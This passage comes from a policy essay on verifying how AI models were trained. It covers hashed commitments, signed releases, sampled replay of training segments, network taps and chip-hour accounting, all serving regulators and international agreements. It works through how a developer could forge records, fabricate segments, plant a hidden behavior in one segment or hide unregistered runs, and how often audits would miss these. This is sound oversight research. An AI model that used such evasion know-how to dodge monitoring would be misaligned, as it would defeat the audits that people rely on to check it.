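4. The publisher posts the signature and proof next to the model, and anyone who downloads it can check both.

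The publisher can also watch the log for signatures it didn't make, as website owners watch for certificates they didn't request. Hashing and signing all the files of Llama 3.1 405B, about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes on one large server, of which signing took less than a second.

Logging signed models takes few resources and is useful, but it protects against outsiders who tamper with an honest publisher's model. Training records have to provide a check on the publisher itself. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that a signature gives no information about how a model was produced. A developer that broke the agent rule could still truthfully sign its finished weights, because the log entry shows only that the publisher approved those files by a certain date. To cover the months before that date, the developer has to commit to its training records during the run.

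Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that developers commit to a list of their training data. A developer could then prove that a particular document was or wasn't on the list without revealing the rest. That could help with copyright disputes, but it wouldn't prove that the developer trained on the data it listed.

The two kinds of log would work well together. If the last commitment of a run contains the hash that the publisher later signs, anyone who downloads the model can trace it to a particular chain of commitments. Both logs must use the same hashing method, since a Merkle root over blocks of weights differs from a hash of the files on disk.

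### What could play the browser's part

Model hubs, the websites where developers publish downloadable models, have the role most like a browser's. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could check each signature and show users that a model is verified. Few models would carry that label at present, because fewer than 2% of those on Hugging Face, a popular hub, used its existing signing option. Browsers changed how certificate authorities behaved by refusing to load pages, and to have a similar effect on developers, a hub would have to refuse uploads that fail the check.

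A government could go further and require a complete committed history before a developer deploys a large model. The developer would start a chain before training and commit every hour. At the end, it would open one item in the last commitment, the hash of the final weights. The recipient would check the chain for unexplained gaps and sign a certificate for that hash. Before running the model, the host would hash the weights and check for a matching certificate.

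A complete chain may still contain no real training records. A developer could hash 1,440 files of random numbers, one an hour for 60 days, and the recipient would find no gaps. The recipient should therefore sign only after an auditor has opened and tested a sample of the records. This would make approval much slower than a browser's check, which takes a fraction of a second.

It is also hard to find someone independent to do the final check. A browser runs on the visitor's computer, which the certificate authority doesn't control. Most people use a large model over the internet and receive only its answers, so they can't hash the weights. A cloud company could check the models it hosts, but a developer with its own data center would be checking itself unless an inspector had access. Anyone can hash a downloadable model, but nobody can stop people from running unapproved copies on their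 own machines.

The change was easier for browsers because certificates expire. The longest lifetime allowed for a new certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will reach 47 days by March 2029, so old unlogged certificates soon disappear. Models don't expire, and a model trained before the rule can never acquire a record committed during its training, so the rule would have to exempt existing models. Developers could register the hashes of those models on the day the rule took effect, so that nobody could later pass off a new model as an old one. Developers also keep altering models after release, by training them further or by rounding the weights to save memory. Each altered version has a new hash, so it would need its own entry naming the model it came from.

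My main doubt about a strict rule would be the cost of an honest mistake, if this were left to the recipient's discretion alone.

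## Opening the commitments and checking them against the computation

Before a recipient certifies a finished model, an auditor has to open some of the commitments and test the records they cover. The auditor can start with checks that take seconds and re-run parts of the training only if the records pass.

### Matching the files to their hashes

Suppose an auditor visits after the 60-day run and asks for the configuration file from the first day. If the engineer has changed 35,000 agent steps to 15,000 in that file, it no longer matches the committed root, and the auditor has already found a problem. The developer might refuse to open the commitment, but Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

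This check takes only as long as reading the files. One processor core hashing 2 GB per second needs about half an hour for a 4 TB checkpoint, so 100 cores could check all 518 checkpoints of the run in about three hours.

The auditor can then compare the opened records with each other, again without running any training. The agent steps in the data order should add up to the number in the configuration, and the metrics should have an entry for every step. A developer that committed a false configuration on the first day but let its software commit the true data order would fail this check. If the developer falsified both consistently, the auditor has to examine the weights.

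### Following the chain to the finished model

Next, the auditor has to rule out the possibility that the developer committed the records of a run that followed the rules but released the model from a different run that didn't.

*OVIG*, the design for checking training by sampling, prevents this through the way it lays out the commitment. The trainer commits one ordered list of states, each with the weights and any optimizer state:

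```
root = Merkle root of (S0, S1, S2, ..., S518)

segment 1 runs from S0 to S1
segment 2 runs from S1 to S2
...
segment 518 runs from S517 to S518
```

Each segment ends with the same entry that begins the next one, so the developer can't switch models between segments. The auditor also checks that S0 contains the declared starting weights and that S518 contains the weights of the submitted model. If the developer rounded the weights for release, the auditor has to round those in S518 the same way before comparing them.

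In the SciCheck design, Nguyen and colleagues instead record a separate start and end for every segment. The end record holds only the weights, so a trainer could alter the optimizer state between segments unnoticed, even if the auditor compares each end record with the next segment's start record. Including the optimizer state in both records would be safer.

A continuous chain can still contain an impossible step. The developer could list nine checkpoints from the permitted run, followed by the later checkpoints of the forbidden one. All the hashes would match, but no training would lead from the ninth checkpoint to the tenth. That would be the only false segment out of 518, so an auditor who re-runs a few segments at random would probably miss it.

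### Quick tests of every segment

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that take little enough compute to apply to every segment. Their goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data, is that a trainer should be able to convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model, and should fail with any other dataset.

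One test measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints. When Choi and colleagues joined two runs of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the distance jumped at the join. It also rose visibly when they secretly added 50% more of the usual text to a segment, or 5% more of a different kind (computer code).

Another test uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, the memorization score is

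```
M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d
```

The score tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then fades. If the developer claims that it trained on certain documents in a segment, but the scores for those documents don't rise at the end of that segment, the claim is probably false. Testing 1% of the examples in each segment would add about 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

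Choi and colleagues also use a hash of the whole dataset to set the random seed for the initial weights and the data order. Changing a single character of the data would then completely change the order, which makes it much harder to invent a second dataset that produces the same model.

These tests miss small additions, such as a few documents that plant a hidden behavior. They also don't cover reinforcement learning, because the dataset doesn't exist when the seed has to be computed. The auditor therefore depends more on replay for the agent rule.

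### Re-running short segments

To replay a segment, the auditor loads the committed weights and optimizer state, trains on the committed data for the stated number of steps, and compares the result with the next committed checkpoint.

The idea dates from 2021, when Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning to let a model's creator prove ownership. The creator keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A checker confirms that the initial weights look random, re-runs some of the segments, and accepts each one if the new weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Researchers later showed that people could forge the records early versions relied on. Shavit adds that a regulator faces a harder problem than a court settling an ownership dispute, because a developer hiding a violation knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on forgery than on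 training.

Replay takes at least as much compute per step as the original training, so the auditor can replay only a sample of the segments. The developer must not know which segments are in the sample until it has committed all segments. Otherwise it could train the sampled segments honestly and make up the rest.

In *OVIG*, a hash determines the sample:

```
seed = H("audit" || root of final model || root of states || public value)
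```

The public value is a random number, for example from a randomness beacon, that nobody knows until the developer has posted both roots. Without it, the developer could compute the sample in advance and keep changing one salt, which changes the root and therefore the sample, until the sample included no false segments. A forgery with a 5% chance of passing would need about 20 attempts on average, which would take almost no time.

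The SciCheck design draws part of the sample after each epoch, so that the scientist can delete the checkpoints that the auditor won't need. But if the total is fixed at ten segments and all ten are drawn by the middle of the run, the scientist knows that nobody will check the second half. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with the same probability instead. The scientist then couldn't use earlier selections to predict later ones, and could still delete old checkpoints.

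### How many segments to draw

Suppose a run has n segments and a share s of them is false, meaning that nobody computed them as recorded. The first random draw picks a genuine segment with probability 1 − s. If it does, one fewer genuine segment remains, so the next draw is slightly less likely to pick another. The probability that all k draws miss the false segments is therefore

```
P(miss) ≤ (1 − s)^k
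```

For a 95% chance of catching a developer who fabricated a fraction s of the run, the auditor needs (1 − s)^k to be at most 0.05, where k is the number of draws. So k must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s). If 10% of the run is fabricated, this minimum is 28.4, so the auditor needs 29 draws.

| Share of segments that are false | Draws for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
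| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

In the running example, the developer has to hide 20,000 agent steps out of 100,000. If it commits invented dialogue data for those steps, 20% of the run is false and 14 draws will probably expose it. If it commits the real data under a false label, replay will succeed, but the auditor can see what the data are.

The number of draws doesn't depend on the length of the run, but longer segments take more time to check. In the 60-day run, checking 29 segments of 1,000 steps would take 3.4 days on the original chips. With segments of 100 steps, the same 29 draws would take eight hours, but the developer would have to keep ten times as many checkpoints.

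Sampling is poor at finding a single bad segment. If a developer tampers with one of 518 segments, perhaps to plant a hidden behavior, 29 draws have a 5.6% chance of including it.

### What SciCheck found

Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on 2,700 training runs of three small networks: a classifier for particle-physics data, a classifier that told photographs of cats and dogs apart, and an autoencoder that learned to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits. Each network came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters.

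Some runs were honest. In the others, a simulated cheat either reversed the sign of some gradient values at every step, corrupted some of the training data, or stopped training early and fabricated the rest of the record. Each kind of cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the values, the data or the steps.

SciCheck first compares statistics from the submitted run with those from a reference run that the verifying scientist trains. It then replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. It caught every run with reversed gradients or corrupted data, since this cheating affected all the segments. The fabricated runs were harder:

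| Share of the run fabricated | Runs that SciCheck accepted | Limit from (1 − s)^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% | 35% |
| 30% | 2–4% | 3% |
| 50% | None | 0.1% |

The range covers the three kinds of network, and the cat-and-dog classifier did worst. With replay alone, 22 of its 45 runs with 10% fabrication passed. In 21 of those 22, by chance, none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. In the remaining run, one draw landed on the segment in which the cheat had stopped training, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so its result was close enough to pass. The formula doesn't account for this case because it assumes that replay always exposes a false segment.

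The statistics contributed much less, since the detectors could barely tell fabricated metrics from real ones. The most useful statistic was the "effective signal", the square of the average gradient value divided by the average of the squares. Reversing the signs of a share s of the values leaves the squares alone but shrinks the average by a factor of 1 − 2s, so

```
new effective signal ≈ (1 − 2s)² × old effective signal
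```

Reversing 30% of the signs cuts the signal to about 16% of its normal level, which is easy to notice. Reversing 10% leaves it at 64%, and the check missed every such run for two of the three networks. A forger who copies statistics from genuine training keeps the signal normal.

SciCheck wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest cat-and-dog runs and none of the others.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again. Nearly all of this went into the reference run and the statistical detector. Replaying the ten segments, the step that caught the forgeries, took less than a second and a half. Nobody would pay for a second $100 million run to audit the first, but an auditor could skip the statistics and do only the replay. The auditor would still need some honest training for comparison, to learn how closely a genuine replay should match.

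Committing one epoch at a time and deleting the segments that weren't drawn reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For a particle-physics classifier with 300,000 parameters, peak storage fell from 2,312 MB to 140 MB. The developer of a large language model could commit and delete segments daily instead of after each epoch.

SciCheck is good evidence for the sampling formula, but it provides little evidence about how much compute replay would take on large models or how accurate it would be. Llama 3.1 405B has about 800,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the tests. Nguyen and colleagues tried only one way of fabricating a run, in which the forger repeatedly committed the same weights, and they expect that better forgers exist. They have not implemented the ledger. They also chose the segments at the start of each run rather than after a commitment. Their simulated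 forger ignored this choice, so the timing made no difference, but a real forger would take advantage of it.

### Why honest replays differ

Two runs with different random initial weights produce different models, but committed seeds remove that difference. A smaller one remains because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
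100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

In the top line, the chip rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the bottom line, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but they add up huge numbers of values in parallel, and different types of chip divide the work differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a run exactly on one type of chip. On another type they got a different model, even with the same software and seed and every setting for repeatable results switched on.

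A replayed checkpoint may therefore have a different hash from the committed one even if the developer did nothing wrong. The auditor can accept small differences or remove them.

### Accepting small differences

An auditor who accepts small differences needs a limit on their size. SciCheck divides the distance between the replayed and committed weights by the distance the weights moved during the replay. A perfect match scores 0, and a forger who leaves the weights unchanged scores 1. The verifying scientist sets the limit at ten times the largest error in honest replays. For the cat-and-dog classifier, this gave limits from 0.05 to 0.84. The segment with 35 genuine steps out of 50 scored 0.58, so the looser limits would let a forger skip 15 of the 50 steps.

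*OVIG* uses a tighter test, in which the auditor computes the gradient on the same batch of data at both the replayed and the committed weights, then compares the two results value by value. The auditor checks the whole spread of differences because a single total could hide a large change to a few values. The researchers set the limits at three times the differences they measured in honest runs on ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

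In trials on a language model, two classifiers and an image generator, the test caught every false segment made by leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, secretly computing at lower numerical precision, or altering the input. In a simulation, a trainer that knew the test's limits pushed the language model toward chosen wrong answers as hard as those limits allowed. It changed none of the targeted answers, compared with 86% when no test was in place. A simpler test of the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, let the trainer change all the targeted answers when segments were 2,000 steps long.

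Verification would add an estimated 14.3% to the computation if a committee of five checked 5% of the segments, each 2,000 steps long. That estimate is for training about 25 million of a model's 4 billion parameters. The test doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state, and a new model or type of chip might need new limits.

Tolerances can also cause false alarms, which become more likely as an auditor draws more segments. Before the researchers tripled the limits, up to 0.43% of honest segments failed. If 0.4% of honest segments fail independently, an auditor who draws 29 will find at least one failure in 11% of honest runs. With 299 draws, that rises to 70%. An auditor who draws more segments to catch smaller violations should therefore not treat one failure as proof of cheating. It would be fairer to replay the failed segment on a different type of chip and draw more segments from the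 same run.

### Copying the developer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences between chips' results altogether. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. Most of the differences are in the extra digits, which rounding discards, but sometimes a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one chip rounds up where another rounds down. The trainer therefore logs how it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

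This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The auditor needed the log for at most about 25 corrections per step.

Exact replay makes disputes easier to settle. An auditor who has repeated the whole run can compare Merkle trees with the developer to find the first checkpoint where the two runs differ. With 518 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to re-run only one segment to see who is right, and can reject a false accusation from a careless or dishonest auditor.

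However, the method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log for the language model came to about 20 MB per step, which would be 10 TB over 518,400 steps, even though the model is tiny by current standards. Every large model has to be trained across many machines, and Srivastava and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Another objection is that exact replay depends on much more than the chips. Developers use software that merges operations, reschedules them and mixes levels of precision to save time, and *OVIG* argues that this makes identical results hard to achieve in practice. Srivastava and colleagues had a small problem of this kind when a standard random-number function gave different results for long inputs despite having the same seed. They had to write a replacement for the part of the training that used it.

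An auditor replaying a run two years later would need the old libraries, compilers and drivers, and probably some of the old chips. The developer can commit to a list of these, but someone still has to keep them working. It seems sensible to require exact hash matches for stored files and allow a tested tolerance for replay, at least until exact replay works on large clusters.

### Where to open private records

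Replay needs the real weights, data and code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. A company may let its own government's auditor see them under strict confidentiality rules, but a government is unlikely to show them to a rival government.

Shavit proposes opening the commitments in a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The developer brings its files, the cluster checks them against the commitments and replays the chosen segments, and the inspectors learn only whether the files and segments passed. The same cluster can check whether the model complies with the rules, for example by measuring its score on an agreed test.

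The cluster can be much smaller than the developer's own. A 4 TB checkpoint would fill the memory of about 50 chips with 80 GB each, so 128 chips might be enough for Llama 3.1 405B. If the original run used 16,384 chips, each step would take about 128 times as long on the smaller cluster. Replaying 29 segments of 100 steps would take about six weeks, while segments of 1,000 steps would take more than a year. Developers that expect this kind of audit should therefore save some checkpoints close together.

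Both sides have to be sure that the chips compute correctly and that nothing leaks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that small clusters that rival states can jointly secure still have to be built. They also call for tests that detect code and data designed to fool partial replay. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judges that rules on AI in data centers could be verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes includes a jointly verified data center for private computations.

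Shavit warns that keeping such a cluster compatible with developers' systems may be quite difficult, and suggests having it only check results that the developer computes. The auditor could ask the developer to use its own data center to recompute extra checkpoints between two committed ones. An honest developer could produce a series with steadily falling error, but one with a forged record might not be able to.

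A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared cluster, and neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The developer would prove on its own machines that a segment of training leads from one committed checkpoint to the next, and the auditor would check the proof without seeing the weights or data.

The difficulty is how long the proofs take. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million parameters. Their own method took six seconds per step on a similar task, but the auditor had to see everything. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 system that needs less than a second per step at the same model size, but a model with 405 billion parameters is about 40,000 times as large.

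For now, a national regulator can use a secure room and a modest cluster that it controls. Rival governments have more reason to wait for proofs, but to reach an agreement sooner, they will have to build a cluster that both can inspect.

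## What timely commitment leaves undetected

Suppose a developer sends a commitment every hour for 60 days, and all 1,440 arrive on time. The regulator would like to conclude that the developer kept to the 20% cap on agent steps. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The records existed by the time the commitments arrived.
2. They are the only records of that run.
3. They describe the computation that the chips carried out.
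4. Every run that the rule covers has records like these.
5. The model that people use is the one the records end with.

If all five are true, an auditor can open the records and count the agent steps. Hashes committed on time establish only the first, and each of the others needs its own evidence.

### Two records of one run

A developer can use an anonymous timestamping service to date two conflicting records of a run and later reveal whichever one suits it, as the example of the two configuration files showed.

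A regulator's log that accepts one chain per run closes this gap if developers register each run before its first step. The registration should include facts that outsiders can check, such as the data center, the number of chips and the start date. Otherwise a developer could register one run under two names and later report one of them as canceled. If both registrations list the same 16,000 chips in the same week, at least one of them must be wrong.

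The regulator also has to define a run. Suppose the rule exempts runs shorter than 50,000 steps. A developer could register 65,000 steps of ordinary training as one run, then load its final checkpoint into a second run of 35,000 agent steps. Both records would be accurate, but the first run would contain no agent steps and the second would be exempt, so the auditor should add up the steps of every run that led to the finished model.

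### A consistent record of a run that never took place

A developer that commits to 15,000 agent steps while its chips carry out 35,000 can still make the configuration, data order and metrics all agree. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues added outside equipment to their design because commitments produced entirely by the developer can agree perfectly with one another and still describe "phantom computations", the paper's term for computations that never ran.

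Replay exposes many invented records, because an invented checkpoint usually doesn't lead to the next one. But Baker and colleagues want the auditor to establish that a record is both faithful and unique. A record is faithful if re-running the training gives the recorded results. It is unique if nobody could, in practice, have produced a faithful record without doing the training it describes. Replay tests only whether the record is faithful. It also uses the developer's own code, so the auditor has to confirm that the code trains a model and doesn't just load stored results.

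Baker and colleagues list further constraints that would make forgery harder, such as limiting the developer's spare computing power. They acknowledge that these defenses are heuristic and have had little testing.

The agent phase is harder still. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a replay regenerate the model's attempts from committed seeds, but they have not yet worked this out in detail. They recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks that a program can grade.

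Even a record that is both faithful and unique shows only that someone did the training. It doesn't show which chips they used or what else those chips did. The auditor needs independent measurement to find that out.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose attaching a device to the cables between servers to hash the traffic. If the training is exactly repeatable, the developer can reproduce the traffic in a replay, and its hash has to match the device's. Because servers exchange results at every training step, the device can also count the steps. If the chain covers 100,000 steps but the device recorded the exchanges of 120,000, the developer has left out 20,000.

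The device can't detect traffic between chips inside the same server. The software that sends the data also arranges the bytes differently depending on its settings, so someone would have to set a standard arrangement before an auditor could match the traffic to particular numbers in the computation.

### Hashes from the auditor's devices

Cankaya makes such devices, called network taps, the main source of evidence. The design is for rival governments that don't trust each other's chips:

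1. The developer's AI servers sit inside a guarded perimeter, and all traffic across it passes through taps that the auditor has installed.
2. Each tap hashes the traffic in small groups without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes.
3. An optical splitter gives the developer and the auditor identical copies of the hashes. The developer recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else.
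4. The developer keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the file or task that each group of hashes belongs to.
5. Later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The developer feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers at its own site, which check it against the hashes and the manifest and re-run the work.
6. The developer, the auditor and a third party each supply some of those computers. A result leaves the site only if all three sets agree.

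The manifest is still only the developer's claim, but the developer no longer chooses what gets hashed. In the agent phase, for example, if the tools ran on machines outside the perimeter, the model's commands and the tools' replies would cross it. A manifest that labeled this traffic "dialogue tuning" would not match the data.

If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault.

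This kind of monitoring is harder for training than for answering users' questions. A model that answers questions can run on a few hundred chips, and the traffic across the perimeter is mostly text. A training run may fill the whole cluster, so either the perimeter would have to enclose the whole cluster or the taps would have to go on the much faster networks inside it. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap on such a network could fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the taps would have to record random samples. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

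Cankaya calls the design a working draft and invites readers to find its mistakes. It should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Until someone builds and tests such a system, an auditor has to rely on the developer's commitments and on replay.

### A change in one segment

A developer could also train honestly except in one of the run's 518 segments, where it adds a few hundred undeclared documents. Based on the sampling formula, a random replay would probably miss them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this limit and describe their checks as a way to detect large-scale cheating, not to certify every step.

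How much this matters depends on the rule. One segment is 0.2% of the run, so changing it could barely matter for the 20% cap, but a single segment is enough to break a complete ban on certain training data. Baker and colleagues similarly say that their methods might verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily the same rule about 100% of it. A regulator that wants a complete ban would need to run a low-compute test on every segment, or test the finished model's behavior.

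Even if the auditor replays the altered segment, the result may be ambiguous, because a single wrong value looks the same whether a person or a faulty chip caused it. Chips occasionally compute a wrong value without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at about one such fault per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a run of 10 million chip-hours would have about 100 to 1,000 of them.

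Cankaya warns that a developer that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less to fear. But if the auditor treats every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The two sides would need to measure the normal rate of faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In a serious case, the auditor could demand that the developer pause its computing clusters.

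### Runs without a record

If the developer trains a second, unregistered model in the same data center, the first model's records still pass every check. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of checking declared uses of computing power from the task of ruling out undeclared ones, and divide each in two:

| What the auditor has to establish | In the example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
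| Declared work took place as described | The run had 15,000 agent steps | Commitments, replay, network taps |
| Declared work followed the rules | Agent steps were at most 20% of the total | Counting steps in the opened records |
| Known data centers did no other large-scale work | No second run used the same chips | Accounting for chip-hours |
| No large data centers are hidden | No second run took place elsewhere | Tracking chips, satellite images, whistleblowers |

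Commitments help mainly with the first row. Baker and colleagues point out that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. If the auditor would catch 95% of false records but only 10% of unregistered runs, such a developer would not register the run. Its chance of being caught would then be about 10%, and improving replay further would not raise it.

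The missing evidence would come from accounting for all the computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* explains why this kind of monitoring focuses on chips: they are physical objects, so they are easier to control than data or algorithms. An auditor can count the hours for which the chips were active, perhaps with electricity meters, and compare the total with what the declared work needed:

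```
chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)
```

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Suppose a cluster of 16,000 chips is active for 60 days, which is 23 million chip-hours, and the developer declares a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization, the run would take 20.8 million chip-hours, which leaves about 10% of the total unexplained.

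But if the chips really reached 50% utilization, the run needed only 16.7 million chip-hours. The auditor would have overlooked 4.2 million, enough for 20,000 extra steps, which would need about 3.3 million. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming high utilization. An honest developer with slow software would then seem to have spare capacity, so they suggest the auditor might help it run its work more efficiently.

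The auditor could also record the chips' power draw over time and compare it with what the declared work should produce. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that such measurements are noisy and coarse. This can be an advantage when a developer worries about leaking secrets.

Detecting hidden data centers requires someone to track who owns the chips. Shavit calculates that if each chip saved occasional snapshots and there were 10 million AI chips in the world, about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector each year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching runs the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 30 times as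 many inspections because those runs are about 30 times smaller.

Small training runs can still go undetected. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, partly because monitoring anything smaller would intrude on many more people. A regulator can reasonably claim to have accounted for large runs, but not for every run.

### The model that people use

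Even if the records are complete and true, the developer could release a later version of the model than the one the chain describes. For example, it could fine-tune the model (train it a little further) for another 2,000 agent steps on the day after the last commitment and release the result to the public.

If a downloadable model were changed after the final commitment, comparing the released weights with that commitment would show that they differ, but not what was changed. Developers often have good reasons to fine-tune a finished model, such as making it refuse dangerous requests, so each later stage of training should have its own chain that continues from the previous one.

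Outsiders can't hash a model that runs only on the developer's servers. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods, while assurance about training is still a direction for future research. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to tie them to a particular set of weights. Some chips can also confirm that they have loaded the expected model, but the user has to trust the manufacturer, and this method doesn't yet suit the largest models.

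Zero-knowledge proofs are another option. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes several kinds. One proves that a committed model produced a given output, so if that commitment is the last in the chain, a user can connect an answer to the training record. Another proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on test inputs the auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* ties a statement of this kind to the released weights. Such a proof doesn't cover the training steps, so the computation it requires need not depend on how many there were, and it provides no evidence about how many were agent steps.

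Such checks would have to continue as long as the model is in use, since the developer could fine-tune it a month after release. They can't cover copies that other people download and alter. Shavit's scheme excludes small-scale fine-tuning, and Shavit argues that policing it fully would require unacceptable surveillance of people's own computers.

### The case for committing anyway

A regulator doesn't have to prove all five premises to change what developers do. According to a rule that Cankaya takes from earlier research, a covert adversary, which cheats only if it can stay hidden, will hold back when

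```
chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain
```

If breaking the cap were worth $50 million to a developer and the penalty were $500 million, any chance of detection above 10% would be enough to deter it. Even an audit that leaves considerable doubt could provide that chance.

Commitments raise the chance of detection because a dishonest developer has to start lying during the run, before it knows what the auditor will ask. The engineer who writes 15,000 on the first day must then make the data order, metrics, checkpoints and sampled outputs agree with that number for 60 days, since the auditor needs to find only one contradiction. If the developer decides in the sixth week to extend the agent phase, it has to make the change consistent with records it can no longer revise.

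Maintaining a false record for two months would also probably take several people, whereas one engineer can edit an old configuration file in an afternoon. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their verification methods, and note that the success of these two depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

A developer that falsifies its training records can still be caught after the run. Cankaya points out that an auditor can retest old evidence with better software, so the developer would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. If a new test each year had an independent 5% chance of exposing a false record, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 40%. Retesting works only if the developer has to keep the underlying files.

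None of this would stop a developer that expects to gain more than it could lose. A government might expect that, and Cankaya notes that it could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the monitoring system. Commitments also give a developer that wants to cheat more reason to leave a run unregistered. Requiring a committed history before a model can be released would weaken that incentive, but the developer could still use an unregistered model internally.

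Many developers will have no reason to lie during training. A regulator might introduce a cap on agent steps a year after a run, or a model might cause unforeseen harm and lead a court to ask what the developer knew in the third week of training. If the developer committed its records at the time, it made them before it had a reason to falsify them, and it can't change them now.

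## Who would receive the commitments, and under what duty

Dated records are useful to a regulator or a court only if someone outside the company received the commitments, noticed any gaps and asked about them. The best recipient depends on who will later rely on the records.

### Choosing a recipient

| Recipient | Who would trust it | What it would learn | What it could do about a missing commitment |
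|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Its own courts and public | Sender, timing and registration details | Demand an explanation, inspect, fine |
| Commercial timestamping service | Most parties, if its keys are secure | Almost nothing | Nothing, because it doesn't know that one was due |
| Public log | Anyone, if outside witnesses cosign it | Timing, and perhaps the sender | Make the gap visible |
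| International body | Member governments | Timing and registration details | Report the gap to its members |

A national regulator is the obvious choice because it can punish a developer that has no good explanation for a gap. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose something similar, a confidential national database in which developers would have to register advanced models before deployment. They want governments to run it with as little outsourcing as possible, and cite as warnings the reliance on private credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis and shortcomings in how Boeing and the US aviation regulator certified aircraft. Running the database would also help a government build up its own technical staff.

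Commitments need less protection than the contents of such a database. A thief who copied the regulator's whole log would get salted hashes and some information about timing. The details a developer gives when registering a run are more sensitive. McKernon and colleagues list hardware location and the amount of training compute among the facts that could help saboteurs or competitors, so the regulator should store registrations separately and keep them confidential.

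A foreign government has little reason to trust this arrangement. In Cankaya's worst case, a government conspires with all its domestic companies. Such a government could also order its regulator to backdate an entry. An international body would be harder to corrupt this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency already keeps a database of nuclear material that is open mainly to authorized staff and member states. But many governments would have to agree on the rules first, and the body would probably depend on them to act when a commitment was missing.

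It seems best to use several recipients. The developer could send each commitment to the regulator and to a commercial timestamping service, and the regulator could send a daily Merkle root of its log to an international body or a foreign government. Having more than one recipient protects the developer when a recipient's server fails. If each recipient is offline 1% of the time, a developer that makes 1,440 hourly commitments to a single recipient will find it offline for about 14 of them. With two recipients whose failures are independent, both will be offline for only about 0.14 of them. The recipients should compare what they receive, since a dishonest developer could send each a different hash.

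### What the law requires in late 2026

In December 2026, a developer in the EU, California or New York has no legal duty to commit its training records to an outside party while a model is training.

The EU comes closest to imposing such a duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the AI Act as amended by July 2026, providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model, but they give this documentation to regulators only on request. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what it must contain, including the main design choices, the sources of the data, the training time and the number of operations. A developer could write all of this after the run, and the list doesn't mention logs, hashes or checkpoints.

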